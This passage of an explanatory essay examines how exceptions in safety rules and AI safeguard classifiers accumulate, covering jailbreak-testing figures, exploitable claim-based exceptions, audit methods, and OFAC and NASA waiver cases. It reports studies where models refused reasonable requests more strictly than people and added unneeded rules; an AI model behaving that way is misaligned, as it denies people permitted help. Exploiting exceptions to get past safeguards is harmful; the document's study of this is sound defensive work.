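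The researchers also trained classifiers without the examples of permitted topics, using only a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the examples made the classifiers more than 40% more robust to attack, although exceptions might be expected to let more through. This is probably because the researchers set the blocking threshold to keep false positives within a limit. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless question about cleaning products a risk score of 60 and a disguised attack a score of 55. A threshold high enough to allow the question also lets the attack through. If training lowers the question's score to 20, the threshold can drop to 50 and the classifier will catch the attack.

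An exception added to a finished classifier has no such benefit if the threshold stays where it was.

The researchers then left out one group of permitted topics at a time, and the classifiers got worse whichever group was missing. In preliminary work, they added topics that an earlier version had wrongly blocked, which reduced false positives. This resembles how exception lists grow in practice, but the researchers did not report how each addition affected attacks. The tests relied on attacks prepared in advance, so they do not show what attackers would do after studying the permitted topics.

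### Following many rules at once

An AI model could also apply a long list of exceptions badly, which would weaken the safeguard. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 required keywords. With all 500, the best models reached only 68% accuracy. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) notes that the strongest models held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply.

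The 68% figure is already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test on newer models and found roughly a tenfold improvement in a year. But the number of instructions still matters. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), a simple statistical model predicted performance from that number alone, with an error of about 10%.

Keyword tests are an imperfect guide to exceptions because every instruction applies to the same answer. Suppose a model follows each of 100 instructions 99% of the time, independently. It will follow all of them in only 37% of its answers:

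0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Usually only one or two exceptions matter to a given request, and the model would still apply a single relevant exception correctly 99% of the time. However, applying an exception is harder than including a keyword, because the model must judge whether the exception applies.

*SafePyramid* (2026) tests that judgement more directly by giving models a policy to enforce. Nearly all models did worse when the policy included exceptions and conditions than when each rule stood alone, and most did worse still when the policy used an unfamiliar framework. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 54.2% on the main score. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-reading classifier, scored 23.6% when it read the whole policy and 52.4% when it checked one rule at a time, so it could apparently apply many of the rules individually but had trouble combining them.

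Developers of other classifiers report better results with long policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that was 88.4% accurate on policies of 51 to 100 rules. It identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.2% of those cases, compared with 77.1% for policies of all lengths. The developers' smallest model was less consistent, and they caution that their long and short policies also differed in content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

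*AGENTIF* (2025) tested AI agent instructions that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Performance generally declined with longer instructions or more constraints, and the researchers suggest splitting a long task into several shorter ones. The prompt for another classifier, also called *AdaGuard* (2026), similarly tells the model to judge the text against each numbered policy independently.

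The order of the rules can also affect verdicts. *LPG* (2026) shuffled the rules in a policy and checked whether a small model's verdicts changed. The model gave consistent verdicts on 79.6% of the examples, or 89.1% when it reasoned before answering. Average accuracy changed by less than three percentage points in both cases, so an operator who watched only the average would have missed most of the changes. Adding an exception in the middle of a list moves everything after it, so it might change verdicts on unrelated requests.

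A classifier may also keep applying the policy it was trained on after someone edits the written policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained image classifiers on one of five policies and tested them on all five. One classifier learned to call every image safe and scored 0% on the other four policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that larger models adapted better to changed image policies but still made many mistakes. Models had more difficulty with subjects such as privacy and regulated goods than with nudity or violence, partly because those subjects need more precise exceptions. Deleting an exception from the written policy may not fully remove it from a classifier that learned it in training.

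These tests show that a model can misapply a long policy even when nobody is trying to deceive it. None of them measures attempts to exploit an exception.

### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

AI models can also be too strict when a policy has no exception for an unusual case. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) tested 13 models and 303 people on six scenarios, each with ten versions that departed from a policy by different amounts. In one scenario, a shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt was torn when it arrived. Most people (72.7%) would accept the return, but the models usually refused.

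People also considered how far a case departed from the policy. When a delivery address was 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, 59.6% approved the delivery, compared with 9.4% when it was 15 miles outside. The models generally refused in both cases. Google's Gemini models were the most flexible but were significantly stricter than people in 48 of the 60 versions. OpenAI's models were stricter in all 60.

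Asking the models to reason from an ethical theory made little difference, and asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly. Training them on people's explanations worked much better. After just 50 examples, OpenAI's models made more human-like decisions, even in unrelated scenarios.

A model with better judgement would produce fewer false positives, so its operator would need fewer written exceptions. But a customer who tore the shirt at home could tell the same story. DiSorbo and colleagues measured the models' agreement with people, so their results do not show whether the trained models were easier to deceive. A test could give the models equal numbers of true and false stories and count the honest customers they refused and the dishonest ones they helped.

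### Refusals and attacks before and after a change

Several studies measured both kinds of error when they changed a safeguard. Most of the figures below come from *Constitutional Classifiers* and its follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). In both, people and programs tried to "jailbreak" a protected model, that is, to get harmful help from it despite its safeguards. The last row repeats the figures for Anthropic's coding agent.

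| Change | Harmless activity stopped | Harmful activity let through |
|---|---|---|
| Adding classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose by 0.38 percentage points | Fell from 86% to under 5% of jailbreak attempts |
| Improving the prototype classifiers | Fell from an "impractically high" rate to about 1.7% | Fell from 0.5% to a lower rate |
| Checking each answer together with its request, not separately | Fixed at 0.1% for both versions | Fell from 0.019 to 0.009 serious failures per 1,000 attempts |
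| Replacing the 2025 classifiers with the 2026 system | Fell from 0.38% to 0.05% | Lowest rate of serious failures among the systems tested |
| Adding a second stage to the coding agent's classifier | Fell from 8.5% to 0.4% | Rose from 6.6% to 17% |

Fewer refusals do not prove that a company has weakened its safeguard. Raising the threshold for blocking usually reduces wrongful refusals but lets more harmful content through, while a better classifier can reduce both errors. The 2026 system improved partly because it read answers in context and combined several kinds of classifier, not because Anthropic added exceptions.

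The change to the prototype is the most relevant to exceptions because Anthropic greatly expanded the list of permitted topics. But Anthropic also reset the thresholds and made the training examples more varied, so the separate effect of the longer list is unknown. The attacks came from earlier tests of the prototype and weren't designed to defeat the improved version, so their low success rate may understate its vulnerability.

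The third row is a fairer comparison in this respect because people attacked both versions directly. A serious failure was an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on the old version and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. With so few failures, the difference could be due to chance. If both versions had been equally vulnerable and each attempt were independent, testers would have found two or fewer failures in the new version about a quarter of the time.

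The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% is large, although the figures come from different samples of real traffic and the classifiers protected different models. Over more than 1,700 hours of testing in the follow-up, no attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Expert testers outside the main programme did find attacks on an intermediate version that worked across the questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

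The 2025 classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points across all traffic but by 3.4 points for questions about chemistry.

### Splitting a rule into small checks

Another way to reduce false positives is to apply the existing rule more carefully. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, describe a system called GUARDEN that checks images against written regulations in four steps:

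1. An AI model splits the regulation into simple yes-or-no statements, joined by "and", "or" and "not".
2. Another model scores the split and suggests corrections until it stops improving.
3. For each image, vision software looks for the objects, text and relationships that the statements mention.
4. Ordinary code combines the answers into a verdict.

A British rule on gambling advertisements shows how this works. Since 2022, an advertisement breaks the rule if it strongly appeals to children, unless the advertiser has taken steps to reduce the risk. GUARDEN turns this into:

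violation = (the character, the text or the whole advertisement strongly appeals to children) and not (the advertiser has taken steps to reduce the risk)

The exception remains as a "not" clause. GUARDEN reduces false positives without adding exceptions, but it does not remove those already in a regulation.

The researchers tested false positives on rules based on Meta's Community Standards. When they gave an AI model the full text of a rule, it wrongly reported violations in 12.1% of cases. GUARDEN reduced this to 2.0%. The rate fell from 52.8% to 7.8% for the rule on dangerous organisations, and from 33.9% to zero for the rule on bullying. GUARDEN also found 70.0% of real violations, up from 16.5%. Adding exceptions in response to the original false positives would have loosened a safeguard that was already missing most violations.

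Splitting the rules probably explains only part of the improvement, because GUARDEN also used vision tools that the simpler method lacked. Removing its ability to detect relationships between objects reduced its combined score for false and missed violations by 30.1%, and removing the model that checked the split reduced it by 27.4%. The simpler method was also a weak baseline, since the best of the other methods found 54.9% of violations.

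Small checks can introduce their own errors. If a rule has 20 statements joined by "or", and each check independently gives a wrong "yes" 1% of the time, the rule will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless images. A wrong "yes" to an exception instead lets a violation through. The maintainer can still see which check failed and correct it.

Nobody tried to deceive GUARDEN in these tests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that writing out a regulation's logic could help attackers find weaknesses as well as help regulators fix them. GUARDEN's figures apply only to images, but similar splitting may help with text, since gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when it checked one rule at a time.

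### Rules that AI systems write for themselves

AI systems that maintain their own safeguards could change them much faster than people do. Two experiments in 2026 let AI systems add rules after apparent failures.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that responds when an AI agent causes harm, for example by copying a sensitive file to an unprotected folder. A written rule defines the incident and the steps the agent should take to repair the damage. The agent then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future. The researchers tested a coding agent and a simulated household robot on 100 tasks each, and an agent that used a web browser on 50. They ran the same sample of tasks three times.

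| Agent | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household robot | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser agent | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The rule sets stopped growing after the second round. This is encouraging because the agents did not write a new rule for every incident and could refine old ones instead. But the tasks were the same in each round, so there was little new to learn by the third, whereas an agent in normal use would keep meeting new tasks.

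The agents' new rules could only block actions, so the experiment could not show whether exceptions accumulate. It also did not measure how much harmless work those rules blocked. In a separate test, AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks or 35 safe browser tasks, but this test counted tasks wrongly flagged as incidents under human-written rules. The browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks, so it may never have reached many of the actions that could have caused a false alarm. The true false-alarm rate on household tasks could still plausibly be as high as 6%, because only 50 were tested.

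Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, tested whether AI models would add a rule when nothing had gone wrong. They showed five models records of a simple board game in which every move was legal and labelled legal. The models could choose from four protective measures, one of which blocked a violation that never occurred in the records.

None of the 60 runs added the unnecessary rule when the records had no noticeable pattern, but 15 of 60 did when players happened to return to the same square several times. In those 15 runs, the model often cited the repeated moves as a likely violation. Other patterns that did not resemble a familiar game rule did not have this effect. One model produced 11 of the 15 errors, so the 25% rate is not typical of AI models in general.

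The models had been told to remove the failures from "failing games", although there were none. With neutral instructions, no run added the rule. Stating that the list of game rules was complete also prevented the error.

The researchers then let the models revise their safeguards over four rounds. The system accepted any addition that did not make the results worse and never removed anything. The unnecessary rule was in 1 of 60 safeguards after the first round, 8 after the second, 10 after the third and 11 after the fourth. It did no measurable harm, so the results gave no reason to reject it. When the system instead required the model to cite a real failure that each new rule would prevent, none of the 60 safeguards acquired the unnecessary rule, and all still acquired the rules they needed.

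Unused exceptions can survive for a similar reason, but neither experiment measures the long-run growth of exceptions:

- Both added prohibitions, not exceptions.
- They lasted three and four rounds, whereas the Sigma security rules accumulated exceptions over nine years.
- AIR reused the same tasks, and the board-game models had only four measures to choose from, so there was little room for growth.
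- The repeated board-game test ruled out removals by design. In another test that allowed them, a second look led the models to drop the unnecessary rule 88% of the time.
- Neither had users asking for exceptions or attackers looking for ways to use them.

### The missing experiment

A direct test could start with a classifier that reads a written policy with no exceptions. Researchers would collect harmless requests that it wrongly blocks and write an exception for each kind. They would add these in a random order, because otherwise the effect of the twentieth exception could simply reflect what that exception allowed. After 0, 1, 5, 20 and 50 additions, they would measure both kinds of error and compare several versions:

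| Version | What the researchers change | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | Nothing | The starting point for the other versions |
| Easy exceptions | They add exceptions that a user can satisfy just by making a claim | Whether exceptions help attackers |
| Hard exceptions | They add exceptions that require proof from outside the conversation | Whether a higher cost of entry protects the safeguard |
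| Extra text | They add sentences of the same length that permit nothing | Whether a longer policy causes errors by itself |
| Higher threshold | They raise the blocking threshold until false positives match those of the version with easy exceptions | Whether exceptions are safer than loosening the whole rule |
| Regular rewrites | They rewrite the policy after every ten exceptions | Whether rewriting prevents or repairs the damage |

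Researchers should measure false positives on new harmless requests, not the ones that prompted the exceptions. To measure how often attacks succeed, they would need a fixed set of old attacks and a group of testers who can read the current policy. Each version of the policy should face different testers with the same skills and amount of time, since people who have already attacked one version will have learned from it. The difference between the success rates of the old attacks and the testers' attacks would show how much attackers gain by adapting.

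Researchers would also need to know which exceptions the successful attacks used. They could delete one exception and see whether the classifier then blocks the attack. *LPG* used a similar method with rules, removing only the rule that an unsafe example had broken and checking whether the classifier then judged the example safe. Where possible, a program should score the results, as in Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, so that mistakes by an AI judge do not affect the outcome.

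Researchers would need about 430 independent attacks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated attempts by the same tester are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

The clearest evidence against erosion would be that informed attackers succeed about as often with 50 exceptions as with none, while false positives fall. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference in attack success they would accept, and run enough attacks to rule out a larger one. Even if attacks succeeded more often, exceptions might still be the best fix if a higher threshold with the same false-positive rate let through more attacks than the exceptions did. Erosion would look more likely if attacks succeeded more often as each easy exception was added, but not when the extra text was added.

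This design fixes the number of exceptions, so it cannot test whether people add them faster than they remove them. A longer study could ask teams to maintain a policy for several months while they receive complaints about blocked requests. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would also receive reports of harmful requests that got through. If lists grow because teams hear only about blocked requests, the teams that receive both kinds of feedback should add fewer exceptions and remove more. If both groups regularly removed exceptions and their lists levelled off at a similar length, one-sided feedback would be a poor explanation for the growth seen elsewhere.

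## How to audit a list of exceptions

An audit begins with a complete list of exceptions. The auditor then decides which to examine first, tests what they let through, and sets an end date or end condition for each one. Ordinary maintenance doesn't reliably do this. In the Sigma security rules, most exceptions were still in force three years after maintainers added them.

### Take an inventory

The inventory should have a row for every separate value, not just for every rule or clause. If a clause names 12 programs, it contains 12 exceptions, and each may have a different reason. Each row should record:

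- the exact wording, and every rule it affects
- the person now responsible for it
- the reason, with an example of the legitimate activity that prompted it
- the date someone added it and the date of the last review
- the supplier, if it came from outside

Exceptions can be in several places. Elastic's software, for example, has them in single rules, in shared exception lists and in separate lists of values that an exception can refer to. An AI company may have them in its lists of approved users, its customers' contracts, its blocking thresholds and the permissions that users have saved. The auditor should also ask what the safeguard never checks, because TD Bank's largest gaps were whole types of transaction that its software skipped.

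Version histories can supply missing dates and sometimes reasons, but it is easy to match a version with the wrong note. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that pairing rule versions with maintainers' notes by list position was right only 19.7% of the time, because one list left out some entries, and the wrong pairs looked plausible. Matching by date or by the edit's unique code avoids these errors. An exception should keep its original date if only its spelling has changed, or it will look new.

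An organisation that installs a supplier's rules also accepts the supplier's exceptions, usually without reading them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran advise treating installation as the last review an exception will receive. Installation is also a good time for a review because the organisation knows which programs it runs, and can delete exceptions for programs it has never used without bringing back any false positives.

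Exceptions that a purchased AI classifier learned in training are harder to list. The customer can ask for the policy behind the training examples, but will still have to test how the classifier behaves.

### Sort by breadth and cost of entry

Telling someone with thousands of exceptions to review every one is of little use. An organisation can apply Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's two criteria, breadth and the access an attacker needs, before installing a rule, because they depend only on the rule's text. The table shows the results for the 5,336 file and folder names in Sigma's exceptions.

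| Breadth | Special privileges needed? | Number of values | Share | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | No | 657 | 12.3% | First |
| Narrow | No | About 2,700 | 50.5% | Later |
| Broad | Yes | 708 | 13.3% | Later |
| Narrow | Yes | About 984 | 18.4% | Leave alone |

The other 5.5% do not fit into any of these groups.

A broad value that requires no privileges might cover every program in a folder where ordinary users can save files, while a narrow one that requires privileges might name a single program in a protected system folder. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran consider exceptions of the second kind correct engineering.

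The order of the two middle groups is less obvious. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran note that a narrow exception gives an attacker only one file name, rather than a whole region of the computer. But one name may be enough for an attacker who can choose what to call a program. Narrow wording mostly limits harmful activity that fits an exception by accident, and does much less to stop an attacker who makes it fit on purpose.

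Auditors therefore have good reason to put narrow exceptions that need no privileges second in the review order. Many are also easy to fix. If an exception names only a program, the maintainer can add the protected folder where that program belongs, which moves the exception into the safest group.

Broad exceptions that take privileges to use matter most in rules meant to catch intruders who already have those privileges. The shadow-copy rule, for example, has an exception for Windows' installation folders. An organisation can replace that exception with one for the backup programs it runs.

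This method does not work for exceptions based on text that the attacker writes. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran analysed another 1,573 values separately, including parts of typed commands, because an attacker needs no privileges to choose how a command is worded. An auditor can judge these exceptions by how specific their wording is. The median command-line exception was 19 characters long, and 20% had fewer than eight characters. A short exception can still be precise, so length only suggests which exceptions to examine.

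### Adapt the scales to a written AI policy

The user controls every word of a request to an AI model, so how hard it is to qualify for an exception depends on what the company checks outside the conversation.

| Condition in the exception | What a dishonest user must do | Cost of entry |
|---|---|---|
| The user says they are a nurse | Type a false sentence | Almost none |
| The account has a hospital email address | Obtain or take over such an account | Moderate |
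| The company has verified the user's identity and job | Deceive the company, or misuse a verified account | High |
| The company has verified the user, and the hospital confirms the project | Do the same and also deceive the hospital | Higher still |

These conditions can become easier or harder to satisfy even if nobody edits the policy. For example, the second condition becomes easier to satisfy if criminals start selling stolen hospital accounts.

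An exception's breadth is harder to judge from its wording, because a short phrase can permit far more than a long paragraph. The best measure is the number of requests the classifier would refuse if the exception were removed, which the removal test described below provides.

Auditors should first review broad exceptions that are very easy to qualify for, such as one that allows all questions about toxic substances from anyone who claims to be a chemist. An exception that lets a verified security firm test a single named system can usually wait.

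AI companies should also consider how bad the worst misuse would be, which the Sigma method leaves out. A narrow exception in a policy on biological weapons may deserve attention before a broad one in a policy on swearing.

### Remove the exception and see what changes

The most informative test of an exception is to take it away and apply the rule to recent activity again. For example, suppose an AI company has a policy that refuses to explain how to open a lock without its key, unless the lock belongs to the user. The company could test the exception for lock owners in four steps:

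1. Run a month's requests, say 200,000, through the current policy twice. An AI model may not give the same verdict each time, so this shows how many verdicts change by chance.
2. Delete the exception from a copy of the policy and run the requests through that. Real users are unaffected.
3. List the requests that the current policy allows and the copy refuses.
4. Ask reviewers to judge a random sample of those requests.

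Suppose 3,000 requests are on the list, very few of them by chance, and reviewers find 6 harmful requests in a sample of 300. The whole list would then contain an estimated 60 harmful requests and 2,940 harmless ones, so removing the exception would block about 49 harmless requests for every harmful one. With a sample of this size, the true number of harmful requests could plausibly be from about 25 to 130.

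Finding no harmful requests proves less than it seems to. If a share *p* of the requests is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 harmless cases in a row, the company can be 95% confident only that the harmful share is below about 1%:

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

As many as 30 of the 3,000 requests could still be harmful. With a sample of only 30 and no harmful cases found, up to about 300 requests (10%) could be harmful.

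Whether 30 harmful answers are acceptable depends on how serious the harm is. If the company considers one harmful answer 50 times as bad as one wrongful refusal, then 30 harmful answers are as bad as 1,500 wrongful refusals, and the exception is worth keeping because it prevents at least 2,970. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad, the exception could do much more harm than good, and the company would need a larger sample or a stricter condition.

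Reviewers can add requests from accounts that the company later suspended, since these requests are more likely to be harmful. They should keep them separate from the random sample, because requests selected as suspicious can't be used to estimate how common harm is.

The test has a more serious weakness when an exception depends on a user's claim that reviewers can't check. A reviewer who reads "I'm locked out of my own shed" has no more evidence than the classifier had. If most burglars tell a believable story, reviewers might count 60 harmful requests when there were 600. The company could ask a random sample of users for proof of ownership, but some honest users would refuse or give up. The results for this kind of exception are best treated as a minimum estimate of harm.

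A safeguard's benefit may also be impossible to measure if nothing goes wrong without it. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a system that checks AI agents' actions against an editable policy. In its trials, the agents committed no violations even without the system, so the researchers could not tell whether it made them safer. A removal test has the same problem if it covers a month when nothing would have gone wrong anyway.

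For a rule that sends alerts to staff, the auditor should also estimate how long staff would need to check the alerts that would return if the exception were removed. If those alerts would leave staff too little time for alerts about real attacks, removing the exception could make the safeguard worse.

### Test the exception with attackers in mind

Recent traffic doesn't show who else could have used an exception, so the company should authorise testers to read the policy and try to qualify dishonestly. They should record which exceptions failed, how many attempts succeeded, and how much time and money each success took. If testers can satisfy a condition listed as difficult in ten minutes, the auditor should lower its difficulty rating in the inventory.

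Each exception also needs a few permanent test cases. Some should be legitimate requests that the exception is meant to allow, and others should be harmful requests that nearly qualify. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a security system for AI agents' use of tools, recommends that people who didn't write the policy write some of the test scenarios. Someone who wrote an exception will probably test the cases they had in mind when writing it.

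*ToolGuardian* also recommends mutation tests, in which a developer alters a rule to see whether the existing tests detect the change. For an exception, the simplest alteration is to delete it. If every test still gives the same result, the tests do not cover that exception. The developer can then make the exception much broader and check whether any of the harmful cases gets through.

The company should rerun the whole set after every edit, including old harmful cases that seem unrelated. *Jev-Guard* compared results across edits to a policy and found failures that followed the edits. The paper also cautions that the part of its system that grants permission was not tied to the most detailed level of the policy, so it could not show that the system would enforce every edit. It tested one version of one model and a small number of constructed edits, which is enough to show that changing the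 text may not change the behaviour as intended, but not how often that happens.

Ordinary software applies a given rule the same way each time, so a small set of tests can check much of its behavior. But *ToolGuardian* warns that consistent results can still be wrong, since a program can apply a bad exception exactly as written. AI models may be both inconsistent and wrong, and nearly all of those tested in *SafePyramid* did worse when a policy included exceptions.

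### Check whether anything else covers the gap

An exception is less dangerous if another safeguard catches what it lets through. About a quarter of the attack techniques in the Sigma study had only one rule, so auditors should review exceptions to those rules sooner. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that when someone proposes an exception, software could show whether the rule is the only one for its technique.

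An auditor can't tell from labels alone whether a second rule would work. Some Sigma rules have the wrong label, and 11.2% of the main collection are labeled with an attacker's general aim but no technique. Two rules may also share an exception list, so the same exception disables both. The auditor should run the harmful cases from the removal test with the exception in place and see whether any other rule responds. For an AI agent, the other safeguard might be a limit on which files it can open or a requirement that a person approve payments.

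The response has to lead to action as well. An alert that nobody reads doesn't close the gap.

### Set an end date and a condition for withdrawal

An end date means someone has to decide to keep an exception, which would otherwise stay in force until someone decided to remove it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend giving every exception an expiry or review date, as Microsoft already does for many exceptions in its email service.

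How long an exception lasts before it needs renewal should depend on its risk. Suppose a company has 400 exceptions. If they all expire every 30 days, staff must decide on more than 90 renewals a week and will probably start approving them without looking. If they all last a year, staff have only about eight renewals a week, but a dangerous exception may stay in place for many months. The company could set broad exceptions that are easy to qualify for to expire after 30 days, and narrow ones with strong checks to expire after a year.

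Letting an exception expire suddenly can also cause trouble, because it may be keeping a payroll system running or letting a website renew its security certificate. The owner should receive a warning before the exception expires and rerun the removal test. If nobody claims the exception, the operator can spend two weeks recording what the rule would have blocked, then start blocking.

The person who adds an exception should also write down what evidence would end it early, much as payment firms lose one exemption when their fraud rate stays too high. For the lock policy, the company might withdraw the exception if reviewers find three or more harmful requests in a monthly sample of 300. A sample will reach this limit about 94% of the time if 2% of the allowed requests are harmful, and about 2% of the time if only 0.2% are. The company can choose a different limit, but should do so before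 seeing the results, when nobody has a reason to defend a particular answer.

### A sanctions exception that outlived its reason

American banks screen customers and payments against economic sanctions lists, and many of the matches are false. A customer may have a name similar to one on a list. After investigating, a bank can add the customer to a "false hit list", a kind of allowlist that stops the same match from raising another alert.

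The sanctions are the responsibility of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury. OFAC's *False Hit Lists Guidance*, issued in October 2015, accepts these lists as a common and legitimate practice but asks organisations to reassess the names on them. It suggests four measures:

- Compliance staff should help write the guidelines for the list and oversee it, with periodic reviews.
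- When a new or changed entry on the sanctions list resembles a name on the false hit list, the old exception should not automatically suppress the new alert.
- The organisation should amend the list when the sanctions rules change.
- A meaningful change in a customer's details, such as its owner, address or line of business, should trigger a review.

OFAC's *Enforcement Information for October 21, 2015* (2015), published the same day, illustrates the third measure. It describes a carpet company, a customer of M&I Bank, which later became part of BMO Harris. The word "Persian" in the company's name kept setting off the bank's sanctions software, so in May 2009 the bank put the company on its false hit list. At the time, a general licence allowed Americans to import Iranian carpets.

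OFAC revoked that licence on 29 September 2010, but the bank left the exception in place. Between 3 February and 10 March 2011, the bank broke the sanctions by processing six payments for Iranian carpets, totalling $67,357.

A yearly expiry date would not have prevented this. The bank added the exception on 29 May 2009, so the first renewal would have come four months before the licence ended, when the exception was still justified, and the second more than two months after the last payment. With reviews every three months, one would have fallen between the change in the law and the first payment. A review triggered by the change would have come even sooner.

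The bank had procedures for updating its internal list when names on the official sanctions list changed, but not when the sanctions changed in other ways. An AI company could leave a similar gap if it reviewed its exceptions when it changed a model but not when it gave the model a new tool.

M&I also had a second chance to stop most of the payments. When another bank held up the first one and asked questions, an M&I employee learned that the money was for Iranian goods. The employee did not tell the compliance department, and five more payments followed. OFAC issued a formal finding of violation without a fine, partly because no managers knew what was happening and M&I cooperated. OFAC also thought M&I may not have understood the risk of leaving such a list unreviewed.

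This is one small case, and it came to light because something went wrong. It gives no estimate of how often old entries on false hit lists cause harm, or how many violations OFAC's guidance has prevented.

### Space Shuttle waivers

NASA's experience with the Space Shuttle shows that a list of exceptions can become unmanageable and that a determined review can remove many of them. When part of the Shuttle failed to meet a requirement and NASA could not redesign or replace it, managers could grant a waiver, a written exception that let the Shuttle fly anyway.

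After the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) examined NASA's list of critical items. Of the 5,396 hazards on the list, 4,222 could destroy the Shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had waivers for 3,233 of these, and had left more than 36% of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. The Board called the information system "exceedingly difficult to manage" and found that only the most expert users could make good use of the database section on waivers.

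Columbia was destroyed because a piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing. The old waivers did not themselves cause the loss, but the Board took the unreviewed waivers as a sign that NASA was not tracking changes in risk.

NASA had a process for approving waivers, but it was not enough. The Board quotes a 1988 review, conducted after the loss of the shuttle Challenger, which found that NASA's waiver decisions were subjective and had few consistent criteria. The written reasons seemed biased toward proving that a design was safe. A reviewer who checks only whether an exception has a reason on file would have approved many of these waivers.

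NASA reviewed all its waivers before flying again. Its final plan for the return to flight (2007) required each team to check the engineering case for every waiver and look for risk that had gradually increased over the years. If a requirement had many waivers, the team had to consider whether the requirement itself needed changing. The same question is useful for an AI policy, because ten exceptions that all correct the same misunderstanding are a reason to rewrite the rule.

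*NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reports that the review took two years and reduced the number of waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Many had covered parts that no longer flew or systems NASA had since redesigned, and some were duplicates. A single type of problem could produce hundreds of waivers. *Backstop*, an article from shortly before the next launch, gives about 300 waivers for Discovery, compared with about 6,000 when Columbia was lost. NASA's own plan mentions an original set of 650. About half of those related to electromagnetic interference, and most of that half were obsolete. The totals probably count different things, but all three sources suggest that much of the list was out of date.

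But a one-time clean-up does not last. NASA had also purged its waivers after the Challenger accident in 1986, and Kelly notes that most of the waivers in force in 2003 had been there since that purge. This fits the prediction that removals come in batches after incidents. It also supports regular expiry dates, which prompt a review without another disaster.

NASA also changed who had to agree to a waiver. The Board had recommended giving the decision to an independent technical authority instead of the Shuttle programme, which was under pressure to keep to its schedule. Under NASA's 2007 plan, the programme manager still approved waivers but needed the independent authority's agreement. An AI company could similarly require someone outside the product team to agree before it renews any high-risk exception.

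The shorter list's effect on the Shuttle's safety is harder to judge. Deleting a waiver for a part that no longer flies removes no danger, although it may help managers notice the dangers that remain. On the next flight, in 2005, a foam ramp came off the fuel tank. NASA says the foam failed in a way its risk assessment had not considered. A review of existing waivers could not have found that problem, because nobody had written a waiver for it.

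### What an audit costs

Sorting the exceptions first saves most of the labour. If each Sigma value took 15 minutes to examine, one person working full time would need about eight months to check all 5,336, but only about four weeks to check the 657 that come first. The removal test takes little labour for software rules because a computer runs most of it. For an AI policy, the company must pay to run its classifier on the old requests and have people read the samples. At two minutes each, 300 requests take ten hours to read, so a company that tests 50 exceptions this way every month needs about three full-time reviewers.

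Reading users' conversations also intrudes on their privacy. The company should tell users that it may review their conversations, limit who has access and remove names where it can. Some business customers do not let the company keep their conversations, so auditors have fewer records to replay and may miss the exceptions those customers use.

The biggest drawback of removing an exception is often that false positives return. In the lock example, the safeguard would refuse 2,940 harmless requests a month without the exception. Some of those users would complain, and others would turn to a product with weaker safeguards. If users can switch off the safeguard, a burst of wrongful refusals could lead them to do so, leaving them with no protection. The company can limit the damage by first removing the exception for 1% of users, which would cause about 29 wrongful refusals in a month, and watching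 how those users respond.

Narrowing an exception may work better than removing it, because a narrower condition might stop most of the harmful requests and still allow most of the harmless ones. Auditors can compare several wordings by replaying the same traffic against each, but the best one needs a final test on requests that weren't used to choose it.

### What an audit cannot settle

An audit can identify exceptions that are broad, easy to satisfy and long unreviewed, but these are not necessarily mistakes. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran stress that whether an excepted activity is harmless depends on where the rule runs, even when its text is the same. A broad exception for a backup program may be right in a company that uses the program on every computer, while even a narrow one may be wrong in a company that has never installed it.

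For an AI model, the setting includes the user's intentions. A nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a fatal dose, and both can give a convincing reason. Better verification makes it clearer who is asking, but a real nurse can also be a poisoner. Even with more data about the exception, the company still has to decide how many nurses it is willing to refuse in order to stop one poisoner.
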